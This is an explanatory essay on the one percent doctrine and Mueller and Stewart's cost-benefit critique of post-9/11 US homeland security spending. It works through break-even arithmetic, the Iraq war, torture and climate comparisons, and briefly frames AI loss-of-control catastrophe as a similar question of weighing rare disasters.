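# The one percent doctrine, the cost-benefit case against post-9/11 security spending, and AI catastrophe

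## How governments weigh rare disasters

Governments have to decide how much to pay to remove a small chance of a very large loss. The United States faced that decision after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly told officials to treat a one percent chance of a nuclear-armed al-Qaeda as a certainty, a rule now known as the one percent doctrine. Mueller and Stewart (2011), a political scientist and an engineer, estimated in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that the domestic response cost more than a trillion dollars over ten years, and they judged the added spending excessive. A similar argument has since developed about artificial intelligence. Some researchers warn that advanced AI could cause a disaster far larger than any terrorist attack, and their critics suspect them of the same overreaction. Both disputes depend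 on a few ideas from economics and risk analysis.

### The attacks and the response

Nineteen hijackers sent by al-Qaeda, the Islamist group that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, took over four airliners on the morning of 11 September 2001. They were armed with small knives, box cutters and cans of Mace or pepper spray. They flew two of the planes into the towers of the World Trade Center in New York, both of which collapsed, and a third into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US military. The fourth, meant for the Capitol or the White House, crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, counted more than 2,600 dead at the World Trade Center, 125 at the Pentagon and 256 on the planes.

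Congress soon created the Transportation Security Administration, which took over the protection of air travel. President George W. Bush set up a White House Office of Homeland Security in October 2001, but his administration opposed anything bigger until June 2002. According to Painter (2023), in *The Department of Homeland Security*, Bush signed the law creating the new department on 25 November 2002, and the law gave officials until 1 March 2003 to move the main operating agencies into it. Twenty-two agencies moved, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Bush's officials called this the most sweeping change to the federal government since 1947. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Department of Homeland Security* reports both that claim and the doubts of some experts. According to Mueller and Stewart, annual federal spending on homeland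 security rose from $20.1 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009, an increase of about $50 billion after inflation.

### A barrier on a dangerous road

Outside national security, American officials normally use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They compare what the measure costs with the dollar value of the harm it prevents.

A county has a sharp bend on a mountain road. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a driver will go over the edge and die. An engineer proposes a barrier that would prevent half of these crashes and cost $300,000 a year, including upkeep and the cost of construction spread over the barrier's life.

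To compare dollars with deaths, the engineer needs a price for preventing a death. Economists call it the value of a statistical life, a misleading name because it does not price any particular person's life. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) derives it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If someone will pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, then 10,000 such people will together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value is $10 million. Researchers estimate the value mostly from wages, by measuring how much more employers must pay to fill riskier but otherwise similar jobs. The figure rises with prices and incomes, and the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2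 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

The rest is multiplication. The expected loss at the bend, meaning the probability of the crash times the loss it would cause, is 10 percent of $14.2 million, or $1.42 million a year. The barrier's risk reduction, the fraction of the expected loss that it removes, is one half. So the barrier yields $710,000 of benefit a year for $300,000, and the county should build it. Mueller and Stewart apply the same formula to terrorism, with an attack in place of a crash:

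benefit = probability × loss × risk reduction

This formula uses the probability that would hold without the measure, which nobody can observe once the barrier is up. Ten years without a serious accident could mean that the barrier worked or that the bend was never very dangerous.

Often the engineer has only a rough idea of the probability to begin with. Break-even analysis gets round this by running the formula backwards, to find how likely the event would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

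break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × risk reduction)

For the barrier, the threshold is $300,000 divided by $7.1 million, or about 4.2 percent a year, which is one fatal crash every 24 years. The engineer no longer has to know whether the true figure is 8 percent or 12 percent, because both are above the threshold.

At a gentler bend, where the yearly chance of a fatal crash is one percent, the same barrier would save an average of $71,000 a year and fail the test badly. An official who treated that one percent as a certainty would value the barrier at $7.1 million a year and build it, then do the same at every gentle bend in the county. This mistake would harm the people the money could have protected elsewhere.

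Presidents of both parties have required cost-benefit analysis for major federal regulations since 1981, but counterterrorism largely escaped it. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) found that national security had no working equivalent of the White House's review of health and environmental rules, and urged the government to create one. The practice is disputed even for ordinary regulation. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, because it considered the estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, objects that leaving the benefits out creates a false impression that they are zero. She cites an earlier rule on particles,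 which the agency had expected to cost about $590 million in 2032 and produce benefits of over $22 billion. Treating an uncertain benefit as zero discards the same information about likelihood as treating a remote danger as certain.

### Where the simple method strains

The barrier is an easy case because the stakes are small for the county and the crashes are all alike. For larger disasters, several parts of the calculation become less reliable, beginning with the dollar value of a life. The Department of Transportation warns that a constant value does not suit much larger risks. A value of $14.2 million per life implies that a person would pay $142,000 to avoid a one percent chance of dying this year, but most people do not have that much money.

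How much a government should spend to prevent a rare disaster also depends on its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral government considers only the expected loss, so it would pay as much to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as to avoid a sure loss of $1 million. A risk-averse government would pay more to avoid the gamble, much as a household pays more for fire insurance than the insurer expects to pay out. The usual argument for neutrality is that a state runs thousands of programmes, whose good and bad outcomes tend to offset each other, and that each taxpayer bears only a small share of any one loss. This is a good argument for decisions about road barriers, but it gets weaker as the possible loss approaches the size of the whole economy, because nothing would be left to offset it.

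Probability neglect is the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. Mueller and Stewart, who take the term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, treat it as a form of risk aversion, but it seems better to keep the two apart. If a danger turns out to be a thousand times less likely than officials thought, a risk-averse official will want to spend much less on it, while one who neglects probability will want to spend about the same.

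The estimates can also be unreliable, because many kinds of harm have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total. Suppose that 99 accidents out of 100 cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $1 billion. The true average is about $11 million. But a record of 20 accidents has an 82 percent chance of containing no billion-dollar accident, in which case its average will be $1 million. If it contains one, the average will be about $51 million. Terrorism roughly fits this pattern. Mueller and Stewart cite an average of 420 deaths a year worldwide from international terrorism between 1968 and 2006, and the attacks of 11 September killed about seven times that many people in one morning. Human extinction is the extreme case. No one can ever have a record that includes it, so analysts have to estimate its probability by some means other than counting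 past cases.

Mueller and Stewart reject the claim that multiplying probability by loss breaks down when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. They say the fault lies with how people use the result. They are right about the arithmetic, but a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in the expected loss, and with very rare events it is hard to tell one in 100,000 from one in a million.

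The precautionary principle is a response to that kind of ignorance. It is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. Stern and Wiener distinguish a basic version from stronger ones. The basic version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that scientific doubt should not delay "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Because it asks only for cost-effective measures, this version fits fairly well with cost-benefit analysis. Strong versions shift the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to carry on a risky activity must first show that it is safe. Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush administration did the same in its 2002 security strategy, which required "rogue" states to show that they harboured no terrorists or weapons of mass destruction, or face possible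 attack.

Acting early has drawbacks even when the danger is real. A government that waits for proof will sometimes ignore a true threat (a false negative). If it acts on weaker evidence, it will make that error less often but will more often spend money or sacrifice lives to counter a threat that never existed (a false positive). The precaution can also create a new danger, called a countervailing risk, as when a crash barrier throws a car back into oncoming traffic. The 2003 reorganisation may be another example. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, critics blamed the federal emergency agency's slow response on its absorption into a department built around terrorism, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

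### AI catastrophe and the question it raises

Here, AI catastrophe means a loss of human control over advanced AI systems that does enormous and lasting harm, up to human extinction. People have lost control when they can no longer correct the systems or shut them down. The worst outcomes are existential catastrophes, a category that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about this often state their p(doom), a personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Two people who give the same figure may have different outcomes or time spans in mind.

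The definition covers only loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that nobody intended and nobody can stop. It leaves out accidents and misuse, which make up most of what goes wrong with AI. Accidents include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a hospital's software recommending the wrong dose. The operator can withdraw the product, and such accidents, like the crashes at the bend, happen often enough for someone to count them. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm, as when a criminal uses it to break into a bank or a terrorist uses it to help design a pathogen. Misuse could kill a great many people, but the police and intelligence services know how to look for the people behind it. The categories can overlap, since a system released for a bad purpose might escape the control of the person who released it.

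No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequency. The people who are alarmed may be treating a remote possibility as certain because the outcome is so dreadful, in which case Mueller and Stewart's criticism of counterterrorism applies to them with little change. Or they may be multiplying probability by loss correctly. With everyone alive at stake, even a small probability could leave an expected loss so large that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify large precautions without the one percent doctrine. Deciding between these explanations requires some view of how likely the catastrophe is, how much of the risk a given precaution would remove, and what new dangers the precaution would bring.

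## The one percent doctrine and the case for it

### The briefing in November 2001

In August 2001, Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, met in Kandahar with Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Mahmood had recently retired from a senior post and had helped found Umma Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), a private Islamic group whose members included other nuclear scientists. Peter Bergen, in a review of al-Qaeda's weapons efforts for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, writes that Mahmood met bin Laden twice and told him what infrastructure a nuclear weapons programme needs. Mahmood later failed polygraph tests about the meetings. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron writes in a 2008 London Review of Books essay that a Libyan informant told the CIA that UTN had also asked Libya whether it wanted help with a bomb.

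In the White House Situation Room, two months after the attacks of 11 September, CIA director George Tenet briefed Dick Cheney on the campfire meeting. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, also attended, with staff from the CIA and the National Security Council. According to the journalist Ron Suskind (2006), whose book *The One Percent Doctrine* gave the rule its name, Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event" that the country would have to handle in a new way. If there was a one percent chance that scientists from Pakistan were helping al-Qaeda to make a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind read the passage aloud in a television interview, PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, where it included Cheney's further remark that the issue was not "our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

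Only Suskind reports the quotation, and the passage names no source for it. Publishers Weekly's review, *The One Percent Doctrine*, described him as plainly sympathetic to the CIA and Tenet, though he told The American Prospect in an interview, *Doctrinal Errors*, that he had no allegiance to either. Officials disputed other parts of the book. John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, rejected the claim that the captured al-Qaeda member Abu Zubaydah was insignificant, and others doubted that a plot to release cyanide gas in the New York subway had come as close to being carried out as Suskind wrote. Cheney does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the words, but he did defend the policies. In the American Presidency Project's *Interview of the Vice President by Jonathan Karl, ABC News* (2008), he called the government's surveillance, interrogation and detention programmes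 "crucial" and pointed to seven years without another attack, though it is hard to tell from that record whether the programmes worked.

The danger under discussion is better supported than the quotation. The Washington Times (2007), citing Tenet's memoir, reported that President Bush raised UTN with Vladimir Putin soon after the attacks and asked whether Russia could account for all its nuclear material. According to Johnston's Archive's *Osama bin Laden and nuclear weapons*, Pakistan reported in December 2001 that Mahmood and a second scientist, Abdul Majid, had confessed to discussing weapons of mass destruction with bin Laden.

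How far the rule guided policy is a separate question. Suskind says it framed the administration's responses for years. In Conversations with Bill Kristol (2025), Steve Hayes, who wrote a book about Cheney, called him "sort of the intellectual architect" of the response to the attacks. This supports the claim that Cheney was influential, but not that he worked from this rule.

### One percent of what?

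Cheney's one percent was the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, but retellings often turn it into the chance of something much worse. A few sentences after the quotation, Suskind himself extends the rule to any "1 percent chance of the unimaginable coming true", and he told The American Prospect that Cheney essentially meant terrorists receiving weapons of mass destruction. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?*, refers to a plot with a one percent chance of success.

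Even with expert advice, al-Qaeda would still have had to obtain uranium or plutonium, build the bomb and get it into a city. Bergen reports that all the known thefts of highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2006 came to less than eight kilograms, while the simplest bomb needs about 25. As a purely hypothetical example, a group with a scientist's help might have a 5 percent chance of getting the material and then a 20 percent chance of managing the rest. A one percent chance of help would then mean a one-in-10,000 chance of an explosion by this route (1% × 5% × 20%). An official who treated the help as certain, but reasoned normally about everything else, would put the chance at one in 100, while one who treated the explosion itself as certain would overstate its probability by a factor of 10,000.

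### Three readings

Different parts of what Cheney reportedly said support different rules.

"Treat it as a certainty" suggests replacing a probability of one percent with one of 100 percent. This certainty rule is what most people mean by the one percent doctrine. Benjamin Friedman, then a doctoral student in political science at MIT, points out in *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008) that it would justify paying almost $10,000 for protection worth $100.

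Cheney's remark about a "preponderance of evidence" suggests early action instead. A claim meets this legal standard when it is more likely true than not. People often act sensibly on much weaker evidence. For example, a head teacher who receives a bomb threat will empty the school even if she thinks it is almost certainly a hoax.

The phrase "low-probability, high-impact event" suggests weighing a large loss in proportion to its probability, which is how ordinary cost-benefit analysis calculates expected loss. A one percent chance of losing a city then counts for a hundredth as much as its certain loss, which is still a great deal.

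Weighing each possible harm in proportion to its probability can settle how much evidence is enough, which the case for acting early cannot do alone. Suppose that missing a real threat would do 99 times as much harm as responding to a false one. At a probability of one percent, the expected harm of doing nothing is 1% × 99, and the expected harm of a needless response is 99% × 1. These are equal, so an official should respond whenever the probability is higher than one percent, and Cheney's number is exactly right in this case. But the ratio depends on the response. Emptying a school does so little harm that a chance far below one percent may justify it, while an invasion does so much that the evidence has to be far stronger.

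Some responses are also all or nothing. The head teacher cannot evacuate one percent of the school, so once the chance is high enough she does what she would do if she were sure. This is probably the most charitable way to understand "in terms of our response", and it fits the immediate problem in November 2001 fairly well, since investigators would either question Mahmood or leave him alone. But this reading fits badly when a government can choose between a cheap response and an expensive one, because officials who feel certain will be willing to pay for the expensive one.

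### Why officials might act on so little

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's search for al-Qaeda's nuclear and biological programmes after the 11 September attacks, writes in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) that the group's senior leaders ran the programmes themselves and kept them secret from the lower ranks. He thinks analysts tend to treat an absence of information as an absence of threat, and that by their usual standards they might well have dismissed the 11 September plot as too elaborate to happen. Benjamin Friedman replies that a lack of evidence for a threat is still evidence, though not proof, that the threat doesn't exist.

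Both are right, and how much a lack of evidence should reassure anyone depends on how good the search was. Suppose officials start with a 10 percent suspicion of a plot and find nothing. If their search would have caught a real plot nine times out of ten, the probability drops to about one percent. If it would have caught one only one time in ten, the probability drops only to about 9 percent. Officials investigating a secretive group can therefore reasonably keep a small suspicion even after a long search finds nothing.

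Deterrence had also become less reliable. During the Cold War, the United States relied on the threat of retaliation to restrain the Soviet Union. Stern and Wiener point out that a group with no territory leaves a government no obvious target, and that suicide bombers do not fear death. They add that bombers may still fear disgrace or exclusion from heaven, so deterrence may not fail completely.

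There was also little time to act. Bush told cadets at West Point in 2002 that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long". By the time anyone can prove that a terrorist group has a working bomb, the bomb may already be in a city. Ignoring a real threat can also do far more harm than investigating a false one. If Mahmood had been harmless, questioning him would have wasted some time and upset an innocent man, but if he was helping to build a bomb, ignoring him could have led to many thousands of deaths.

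The officials in the Situation Room were right that al-Qaeda was interested in such weapons. Bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty, and on 8 November 2001 he told a Pakistani journalist that he already had nuclear and chemical weapons. Harmouch (2026) writes that American discoveries after the attacks, including videotapes of experiments with cyanide-based agents and the links to Pakistani scientists, dispelled the idea that this interest was exaggerated. Bergen doubts the group's ability. He reports that al-Qaeda set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for its chemical and biological programme, and that there is no evidence its nuclear efforts got beyond talk. These accounts are compatible, since a group can seriously want a weapon that it has almost no means of making.

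In November 2001 nobody in Washington could be sure that al-Qaeda had no nuclear weapon, but Bergen notes that government analysts had concluded by early 2002 that it had none. This is a good argument for early action when the action is an investigation, because an investigation costs little and improves the estimate that any larger response will depend on.

Later alarms lasted longer. In June 2003 the US government warned that an al-Qaeda attack with weapons of mass destruction was highly probable within two years, but none came. Mowatt-Larssen thinks the American response may have broken up al-Qaeda's programmes, or its leaders may have waited for a weapon big enough to match the first attacks. He also raises the possibility that the warning was wrong.

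### The 2002 strategy and the war in Iraq

The Bush administration made early action official policy in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which promised "anticipatory action" even if "uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Governments had traditionally claimed a right to pre-emptive war, which means striking first at an enemy who is about to attack. Preventive war, against an enemy who might become dangerous later, is much harder to justify. The strategy used the word "preemptively", but Stern and Wiener show that it also covered preventive war.

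The 2002 National Security Strategy also states that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". This leaves out most of the calculation, although it sounds proportional. The risk of inaction depends on the threat's likelihood as well as its size, and officials must then compare that risk with the risk of acting.

Iraq was the doctrine's first large test. The administration argued that Saddam Hussein had to prove he had no weapons of mass destruction. Ari Fleischer, the White House press secretary, said in December 2002 that the burden of proof lay with Saddam, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, built his February 2003 speech to the United Nations around the same demand. Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under President Clinton, agreed. The demand made some sense, because Iraq knew far more about its own weapons than any inspector did. Iraq turned out to have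 no weapons of mass destruction, but a country cannot easily prove that it has hidden nothing. Under the certainty rule, a one percent suspicion is enough for war, so if no inspection can push the suspicion below one percent, an innocent government can do nothing to prevent the war.

Waldron uses Iraq to show where Cheney's reasoning leads, but the example is an imperfect fit because the administration claimed far more than a one percent chance. In recordings that Michigan Public (2007) broadcast, Bush warned that the final proof could be "a mushroom cloud", and Cheney said he believed that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons". Tenet says in the same programme that the CIA did not expect Iraq to have a nuclear weapon until 2007 or later. American intelligence agencies wrote in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will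 have a nuclear weapon during this decade". Waldron guesses that officials who sincerely believed the weapons might exist would have put the chance at one in three or one in five. At one in three, treating the threat as certain exaggerates its probability only threefold.

Bad intelligence explains more of the error about Iraqi weapons than the doctrine does. A writer in The New York Review of Books observes that the CIA's "high confidence" claims about those weapons all proved false. But the doctrine may help explain why nobody caught the mistake. An official who thinks a one percent chance of a threat is enough to act on has little reason to ask whether the true figure is 60 percent or 5 percent. According to Dawn, Tenet wrote in his memoir that he knew of no serious debate within the administration about whether the Iraqi threat was imminent, and of no significant discussion about containing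 Iraq without an invasion. The White House disputed this. Dan Bartlett, a senior adviser, said that Bush "did wrestle with those various serious questions", as another Michigan Public (2007) broadcast reported.

Invading Iraq also risked bringing about the attack that Bush wanted to prevent, and the government knew it. In October 2002 Tenet released part of a closed Senate hearing in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*. A senior intelligence witness had judged it unlikely that Saddam would start an attack with weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future if he did not feel threatened. But the letter warned that if he faced defeat, he might help Islamist terrorists carry out such an attack as his "last chance to exact vengeance". Saddam turned out to have no such weapons, but the war did other harm, which Waldron says included tens or hundreds of thousands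 of Iraqi deaths, a civil war, and an army too busy to fight anywhere else.

Stern and Wiener want officials to do a "full portfolio" analysis before they act, covering the risks that a measure reduces, the risks that it creates, any side benefits, and how terrorists might adapt. Some threats, such as a tip that a bomb is on a particular ship, can move too fast and involve too many secrets for the White House review they propose. That objection is weak for Iraq, because six months passed between the publication of the strategy and the invasion in March 2003, and a White House office can handle secret material.

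### Torture

Many opponents of torture make an exception for the "ticking bomb" case, in which a prisoner knows where a nuclear device is hidden in London or New York and only torture will make him reveal it in time. Waldron observes that the case is persuasive because it assumes the authorities know that there is a bomb, that this man knows where it is, and that they can reach it once he talks. Real interrogators can only guess at these things, but the certainty rule tells them to treat a small chance that all of them are true as knowledge that they are. Anyone who would permit torture in the imaginary case must then permit it in many real ones. American interrogators did torture captured al-Qaeda leaders, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and Abu Zubaydah.

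Waldron concludes that the doctrine "justifies torture", but it does so only for people who already accept torture in the ticking bomb case. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong can accept the certainty rule and still reject torture. Waldron offers the argument as one reason some people refuse to discuss the hypothetical.

Weighting outcomes in proportion to their probability does not remove the problem. If torturing a prisoner had a one percent chance of saving 100,000 people, the expected saving would be 1,000 lives, which would seem to favor torture. An opponent can say that the real chance is far lower, because most suspects know nothing useful and people in pain will say anything. Or she can say that some acts are wrong even when the expected benefits are large. Both objections rely on considerations that none of the three readings includes.

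### Climate change

Critics soon noticed that Cheney applied his rule selectively. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, remarked that even the most determined sceptic must think man-made global warming more than one percent likely, yet the US government had not treated it as certain. Stern and Wiener had found that the right tended to favour precaution against foreign enemies and oppose it for the environment, while the left tended to do the reverse. Both sides used similar language. Bush warned about threats that had not yet materialised, while Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that people who smell smoke do not wait for the house to burn down.

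In December 2009, New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman accepted the comparison and urged Americans to apply Cheney's rule to the climate. He argued that even a one percent chance of a catastrophic, irreversible problem is worth insuring against. He added that if the danger turned out not to be real, the country would still have cleaner energy and depend less on foreign oil.

His argument is better than the rule he borrowed, because neither the insurance comparison nor the side benefits require treating a one percent chance as a certainty. A family pays a small fraction of its house's value to insure it against fire, but would pay almost the full value if it treated the fire as certain. The comparison therefore supports weighting a risk in proportion to its probability, with some allowance for risk aversion. The side benefits reduce the net cost of acting, which lowers the probability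 needed to justify it.

A defender of Cheney could answer that a nuclear attack is sudden, while climate change builds up over decades and leaves time to learn and adjust. That difference is a good reason to respond to the two at different speeds, but it does not explain why a small probability should count as certainty in one case and not in the other.

### Threats created by the response

A deeper difficulty with the certainty rule is that far too many dangers have at least a one percent chance of being real. Waldron gives an example from 2003, when American officials suspected al-Qaeda of hiding the coordinates of targets in the pixels of digital photographs. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station in New York several times that year. Waldron says the suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded. A government that treats each such suspicion as certain cannot rank them, because it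 has given them all the same probability, and it will not have enough soldiers to respond to them all.

The response to a threat can itself create dangers that have at least a one percent chance of happening. Several years after the attacks, an interviewer showed Cheney a poll in which 54 percent of Americans thought the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were creating more terrorists than they eliminated. "I can't buy that," he answered, in a transcript kept by the American Presidency Project, and he pointed to how much had improved in both countries. He may have been right about the balance of evidence, but that balance is irrelevant under the certainty rule. A one percent chance that the wars were producing terrorists who might one day get a nuclear weapon should also have counted as a certainty. The United States would then have had to both fight the wars and avoid them. Cass Sunstein, whose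 book on worst-case thinking Waldron was reviewing, concludes more generally that a universal one percent rule would lead to paralysis.

The rule still fails if it is restricted to nuclear attacks, because either going to war or deciding not to might lead to one. Officials have to compare how likely each danger is, and the certainty rule discards that information. The rule is harmless only for cheap, all-or-nothing measures like questioning Mahmood, where weighing the danger by its probability leads to the same decision.

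Weighting dangers in proportion to their probability allows us to compare them and shows when early action makes sense. Suppose that a nuclear explosion would kill 100,000 people. The Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so the deaths alone would represent a loss of $1.42 trillion. With the illustrative one-in-10,000 chance of an explosion, the expected loss is $142 million. An investigation that halved the risk would be worth $71 million, far more than it costs to question two retired scientists.

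Benjamin Friedman put American military spending in Iraq at $2 billion to $3 billion a week, or at least $104 billion a year. Even if the war had eliminated the risk of such an attack, it would have paid for itself only if the annual chance of one without the war had been above 7 percent. If the bomb would kill a million people, the threshold falls to about 0.7 percent a year, and a one percent chance would be enough to cover the military spending. But these thresholds leave out the people killed in the war. Counting 100,000 Iraqi deaths at the same value per life would add $1.42 trillion to its cost.

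## Mueller and Stewart's case that the spending failed the test

In 2009, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States about $150 billion, and federal, state and local governments spent about $75 billion more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September. Mueller and Stewart set the wars aside and ask whether the domestic money was well spent. They accept that it made Americans safer, since even one extra guard does that. They take their question from the risk analyst Howard Kunreuther, who asked soon after the attacks how much people should pay "for a small reduction in probabilities that are already extremely low".

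### The price of each life saved

Stewart and Mueller first tested the spending in 2008, in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, by dividing the increase by the number of lives it might have saved. By 2007 the federal government was spending $32.1 billion a year more on homeland security than in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. Nobody can count the people who would have died in attacks that never happened, so they tried several estimates of the lives saved.

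Their best estimate starts from a University of Maryland database, which lists 3,338 deaths from terrorism in the United States between 1970 and 2001, or 104 a year. If the new spending halved that toll, it saved 52 lives a year at $617 million each. If it ended terrorism in the country, it saved 104 lives a year at $309 million each. Their most generous estimate assumes the spending prevented one attack as deadly as 11 September in six years, which would have saved 500 lives a year at $64 million each. Federal agencies at the time generally thought it reasonable to pay between $1 million and $10 million to save a life, and even the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million is less than a quarter of $64 million.

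As a check, they listed the plots that American authorities claimed to have foiled and guessed how many people each would have killed. The total was 1,500 over six years, or 250 a year. That included 200 for Richard Reid, who tried to blow up a Paris-to-Miami flight with a shoe bomb in December 2001. Passengers and flight attendants stopped him, so the new spending did not save those lives.

Counting only deaths understates the cost of the largest attacks. Stewart and Mueller argued that including economic losses would roughly double the benefits and including the drag from extra taxes would roughly double the costs, so the two would cancel out. But they later put the total loss from 11 September at about $200 billion, of which deaths account for only $20 billion. Preventing one such attack every six years would be worth about $33 billion a year, roughly what the spending cost before any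 allowance for taxes. Counting all losses therefore brings the most generous case much closer to passing than counting only deaths, which gave a cost of $64 million a life. But Stewart and Mueller saw little if any evidence that the spending had prevented an attack that large.

### The inputs to the 2011 calculation

In 2011 they counted the whole loss from an attack and applied the road-barrier formula, probability × loss × risk reduction.

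The $75 billion on the cost side combines $50 billion in extra federal spending on homeland security, $15 billion in extra intelligence work on threats inside the country, and $10 billion from states and cities. Mueller and Stewart leave out another $10 billion a year that companies were spending on security and $4 billion on terrorism insurance. They also leave out at least $30 billion a year in economic output lost to security regulations, about $10 billion worth of passengers' time spent in airport queues, and $3.2 billion for an estimated 500 extra road deaths a year, which happen because some people now drive instead of taking short flights.

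Over the decade, direct spending, including by companies, was $690 billion, and indirect costs were another $417 billion. Together these make up the "more than a trillion dollars" the article became known for. The break-even calculation uses only $75 billion a year, so it understates the cost.

Mueller and Stewart assume that the defences in place before the attacks, together with a more alert public, removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent, leaving 5 percent. These figures are not measured, but they have reasons to think them generous to the government. Agencies usually adopt the cheap, effective measures first, as a county puts up warning signs before it rebuilds a dangerous bend. A study of shopping centres by the research organisation RAND found that asking people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags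 at the entrances cut it by only 15 percent. Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism for the New York police, thought that the capacity already in place in 2001 had done the most important counterterrorism work since. Ordinary people also stopped some of the best-known attempts. Passengers and crew restrained a man with a bomb in his underwear in 2009, and a street vendor reported the smoking car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

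Mueller and Stewart tried seven amounts for the loss in an attack, ranging from $100 million for a small attack to $5 trillion for a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York.

### How many attacks would justify the money

Mueller and Stewart leave the probability open and use break-even analysis instead. For small attacks, the sum is:

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

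To justify its cost, the new spending would have to stop 750 attacks a year, or about two a day. That number is the cost divided by the loss from each attack. Mueller and Stewart say the spending would have to stop more than four a day, but their figure counts all the attacks that would succeed without the measures, and the spending stops 45 percent of those.

| Attack | Loss | Attacks that would have to succeed without the measures | Attacks the new spending would have to stop |
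|---|---|---|---|
| Small bomb or shooting | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| Larger bomb | $1 billion | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| London, July 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 5 in 6 years | 3 in 8 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 1 in 6 years | 1 in 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central | $5 trillion | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

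Four suicide bombers in London killed 52 people on underground trains and a bus. If the United States would have suffered one such attack each year without the new spending, each dollar of that spending would have bought three cents of benefit.

Mueller and Stewart are also unclear about what "without the measures" means. They define the probability as the chance of a successful attack if nobody had added new measures after 2001. But the 45 percent is a share of the risk that would exist with no measures at all. The older defences had already removed half of that risk, so the new spending removed 45 points of the remaining 50, or 90 percent of it. Using 90 percent in the formula halves the required number of small attacks to 833 a year. That is still absurdly high, so the ambiguity hardly matters for small attacks, though it matters more for a nuclear attack.

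### The nuclear attack at one percent and at 100 percent

If the chance of a nuclear explosion at Grand Central is one percent a year, the benefit of the new spending is $5 trillion × 1% × 45%, or $22.5 billion. Subtracting the $75 billion cost leaves a net loss of $52.5 billion, shown as $53 billion in Mueller and Stewart's table. An official who follows the one percent doctrine treats the same attack as certain, which raises the calculated benefit to $2,250 billion and produces a net gain of $2,175 billion. The guards, the scanners and the danger are the same in both cases, but the official now thinks that a programme that loses money is well worth its cost.

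Mueller and Stewart compare this threshold of 3.3 percent a year with Cheney's one percent, taking his remark from Tenet's memoir rather than Suskind's account. According to Tenet, a senior CIA analyst told Cheney that al-Qaeda probably had no nuclear weapon but that he could not be sure. Cheney answered that if there was a one percent chance, "you have to pursue it as if it were true". His one percent was the chance that al-Qaeda already had a bomb, while the 3.3 percent is the annual chance that it had one and could set it off in a crowded part of an American city. Tenet's wording is also milder than Suskind's, since "pursue" may only mean "investigate".

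If the new spending removed 90 percent of the remaining risk, the threshold would fall to about 1.7 percent a year. One percent would still be too low, but not by much.

The table also considers each kind of attack separately, although the same guards and detectives protect against all of them. Suppose that without any defences there would be one London-size attack a year, one attack like 11 September every ten years, and a one percent yearly chance of the nuclear explosion. With a 45 percent risk reduction, the benefits are $2.25 billion, $9 billion and $22.5 billion, or about $34 billion in total, which is less than half the cost. If these are instead the rates with the older defences in place, the 90 percent figure applies and the total is $67.5 billion, which nearly covers the cost. But in both cases two-thirds of the benefit comes from reducing the risk of a nuclear attack, whose probability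 nobody knows.

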